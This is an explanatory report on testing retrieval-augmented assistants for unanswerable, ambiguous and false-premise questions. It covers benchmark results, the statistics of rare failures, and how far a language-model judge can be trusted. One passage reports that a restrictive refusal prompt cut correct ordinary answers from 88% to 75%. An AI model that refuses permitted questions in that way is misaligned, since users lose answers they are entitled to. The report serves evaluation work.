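A general benchmark of unanswerable questions can be too easy for a specialised assistant, which may decline just because the search finds nothing relevant. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) describes UAEval4RAG, a Salesforce tool that generates questions related to the assistant's own documents. It covers six kinds of request: underspecified questions, questions with false premises, nonsense, requests for a format the system can't produce, unsafe requests and questions the documents don't answer.

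For most categories, a model reads a randomly chosen passage, writes a faulty request related to it and explains what is wrong with the request. The model then checks whether the request fits the category. For the missing-answer category, the software finds recent news on the same topics as the original documents, writes questions about that news and checks that the best matches in the original documents don't contain the answers.

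Peng and colleagues tested three models with documents from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies in three categories. Developers have since replaced all three models.

| Model | Underspecified | False premise | Answer not in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 81 | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 94 | 95 |
| Gemini Pro | 34 | 74 | 77 |

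The models handled missing answers and false premises far better than underspecified questions, such as "Is a pet allowed?" A developer who tested only for missing answers would not have found the largest problem. On a second collection, the models gave acceptable replies to underspecified questions more often, 45% to 70% of the time.

Choosing a system by accuracy alone can have the same effect. One of the search set-ups with the highest accuracy on ordinary TriviaQA questions (88.4%) also had the lowest share of acceptable replies to unanswerable ones (49.0%).

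Peng and colleagues also compared prompts. On TriviaQA, one prompt with instructions on rejecting requests raised acceptable replies from 53.2% to 84.3% without making ordinary answers less accurate. A more restrictive prompt reached 83.0%, but the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 88.0% to 74.8%, and from 49.0% to 16.0% on the second collection. These losses would show up as needless flags, so a test of unanswerable questions needs to include ordinary questions too.

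The scoring does not fully separate good reasons for refusing from bad ones. For an underspecified request, a refusal, a clarifying question, and a reply that covers several possibilities all count as acceptable. An assistant that refuses because its search failed would get the same credit as one that noticed the missing detail.

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines two to six passages to make harder questions, with at least one passage from outside the system's documents. For some questions, the documents therefore contain part of the answer but lack one essential detail. Only about 23% to 28% of replies to these questions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were acceptable, and the share fell as the questions required more steps.

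However, the models correctly answered between 12% and 19% of these supposedly unanswerable questions, presumably because they remembered the answers. A test that counts every answer as a failure would penalise these correct answers. Running each question without documents first would identify many of them.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a system answers 300 independent questions without a silent failure. If its true silent failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

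p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If a test of 300 questions finds no silent failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions would produce about 10,000 silent failures. For large tests, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a failure.

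The limit is much weaker for rare kinds of question. If only 30 of the 300 questions are ambiguous and the assistant fails on none of them, its failure rate on ambiguous questions could still be as high as 9.5%.

The seven versions of a question share a subject and documents, so 300 sets don't provide 2,100 independent questions. A system with a lot of information about *Annie*, for example, may do well on all seven versions of a question about it. Counting sets is safer for the overall rate, with a set marked as failed if any of its seven versions produces a silent failure. Running the same question ten times doesn't add independent questions either, but it can reveal variation in the replies. Google, for example, may produce different overviews for identical searches made seconds apart.

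### How false alarms add up

A test of warnings also has to reflect how common the problem is. Suppose 10% of questions are ambiguous, and a detector flags 80% of the ambiguous ones (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 70% of the clear ones unflagged (its specificity). Out of 1,000 questions, it would flag 80 of the 100 ambiguous ones and 270 of the 900 clear ones, so only about 23% of its warnings would be correct.

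| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clear | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 350 alarms, or 23%, are justified. If the test set had equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, the same detector would produce 400 true alarms and 150 false ones, so 73% would be justified. With the original 10% of questions ambiguous, the detector would need a specificity of about 91% for half of its alarms to be justified.

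A test's overall silent failure rate depends on its mix of clear and ambiguous questions. If a system fails silently on 1% of clear questions and 40% of ambiguous ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 20.5%. If only 10% of the questions are ambiguous, the rate is 4.9%. Developers should therefore measure the rate separately for clear and ambiguous questions, then weight each result by how often that kind of question occurs in real use.

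### When the judge is wrong

Large tests usually rely on a language model to grade the replies. In the UAEval4RAG study, three people labelled 150 replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and three judge models agreed with them 81% to 84% of the time. That level of agreement may be good enough to compare two very different systems, but not to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

Suppose 2% of replies are silent failures, and a judge classifies both failures and good replies correctly 84% of the time. Among 1,000 replies, it flags about 17 of the 20 failures and wrongly flags about 157 of the 980 good replies. The measured failure rate is therefore 17.4%, almost nine times the true rate.

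If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false alarm rate)

Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimated failure rate of (0.1736 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16) = 0.02, or 2%. This estimate is very sensitive to the judge's assumed false alarm rate, and would rise to 3.4% if the tester used 15% instead of 16%. When failures are rare, people should read every reply the judge marks as a failure, as well as a random sample of those it passes.

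The sample used to check a judge also has to be large enough. Oumi checked its citation judge by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. By the formula for a perfect result, a judge with no false positives in 25 overviews could still produce them in up to 11% of overviews.

Models also make mistakes when they write the test questions. Peng and colleagues judged that 92% of a sample of generated requests fitted their intended category. If the other 8% are mislabelled, a measured failure rate of a few percent could come entirely from bad questions.

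A judge may also repeat the assistant's misreading if it sees only the question, the passages and the reply. It does better with a list of accepted readings and neighbouring answers written before the test.

### When test questions don't resemble real ones

Most benchmarks consist of complete, well-formed questions, but people often type a few keywords. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the paper behind the Washington University audit, found that overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches in question form. WashU gives a rate of 9.5% for other searches and 13.7% overall. These figures imply that only about 8% of the searches were questions, and that nearly two-thirds of the overviews appeared for other searches. A test set for such a product should include queries like "annie 1999 cast", as well as searches that name no film.

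Applying a benchmark's error rate to all traffic can also mislead. The Times article estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which is about what a 9% error rate would produce if each of Google's 5 trillion searches a year returned an overview. If overviews appear for only 13.7% of searches, the same error rate gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour. That estimate is still rough, because trending topics and SimpleQA questions both differ from ordinary searches.

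The best source of realistic questions is the assistant's own logs or a trial with a small group of users. Logs rarely record what a user meant, so testers can ask users directly or look for people who reworded a question right after reading the answer. Experts can also write questions about documents they know well, as the scientists did when judging answers about their own papers.

### What each test can find

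The table compares these tests with others described earlier. In the last column, "product" means the tester only needs to be able to ask questions and read the replies.

| Test | What it finds | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and citation audit | Wrong answers and unsupported claims | Whether an error was a misreading; well-supported answers to the wrong question | Product and cited pages |
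| Matched versions of a question | Lost details, unstated guesses and needless flags | Readings that the test's writers didn't think of | Product; control of the documents to remove passages |
| Changes in wording and spelling | Searches that fail when a user writes differently | Whether the system warned the user, if the score only looks for the answer | Product; search results to locate the fault |
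| Unanswerable questions from the system's documents | Guessing when an answer or detail is missing | Confident answers from a page about something else | Document collection |
| Planted pages about a neighbouring question | Answers to the wrong question | How often this happens with ordinary pages | Control of the search results |
| Faulty multi-step questions | Agents that continue past a fault | Misreadings of sound questions | Product; search record to see whether the agent noticed |
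| Repeated answers and confidence scores | Unstable or doubtful answers | Misreadings that the model repeats with confidence | Repeated queries; retrieved passages for evidence checks |
| Probes of internal activations | Signals that a question has no answer | Questions that have an answer but that the model misread | Model's internal states |
| Experts' questions about their own documents | True statements that don't answer the question | Rare failures, because each reply takes an expert's time | Product and willing experts |
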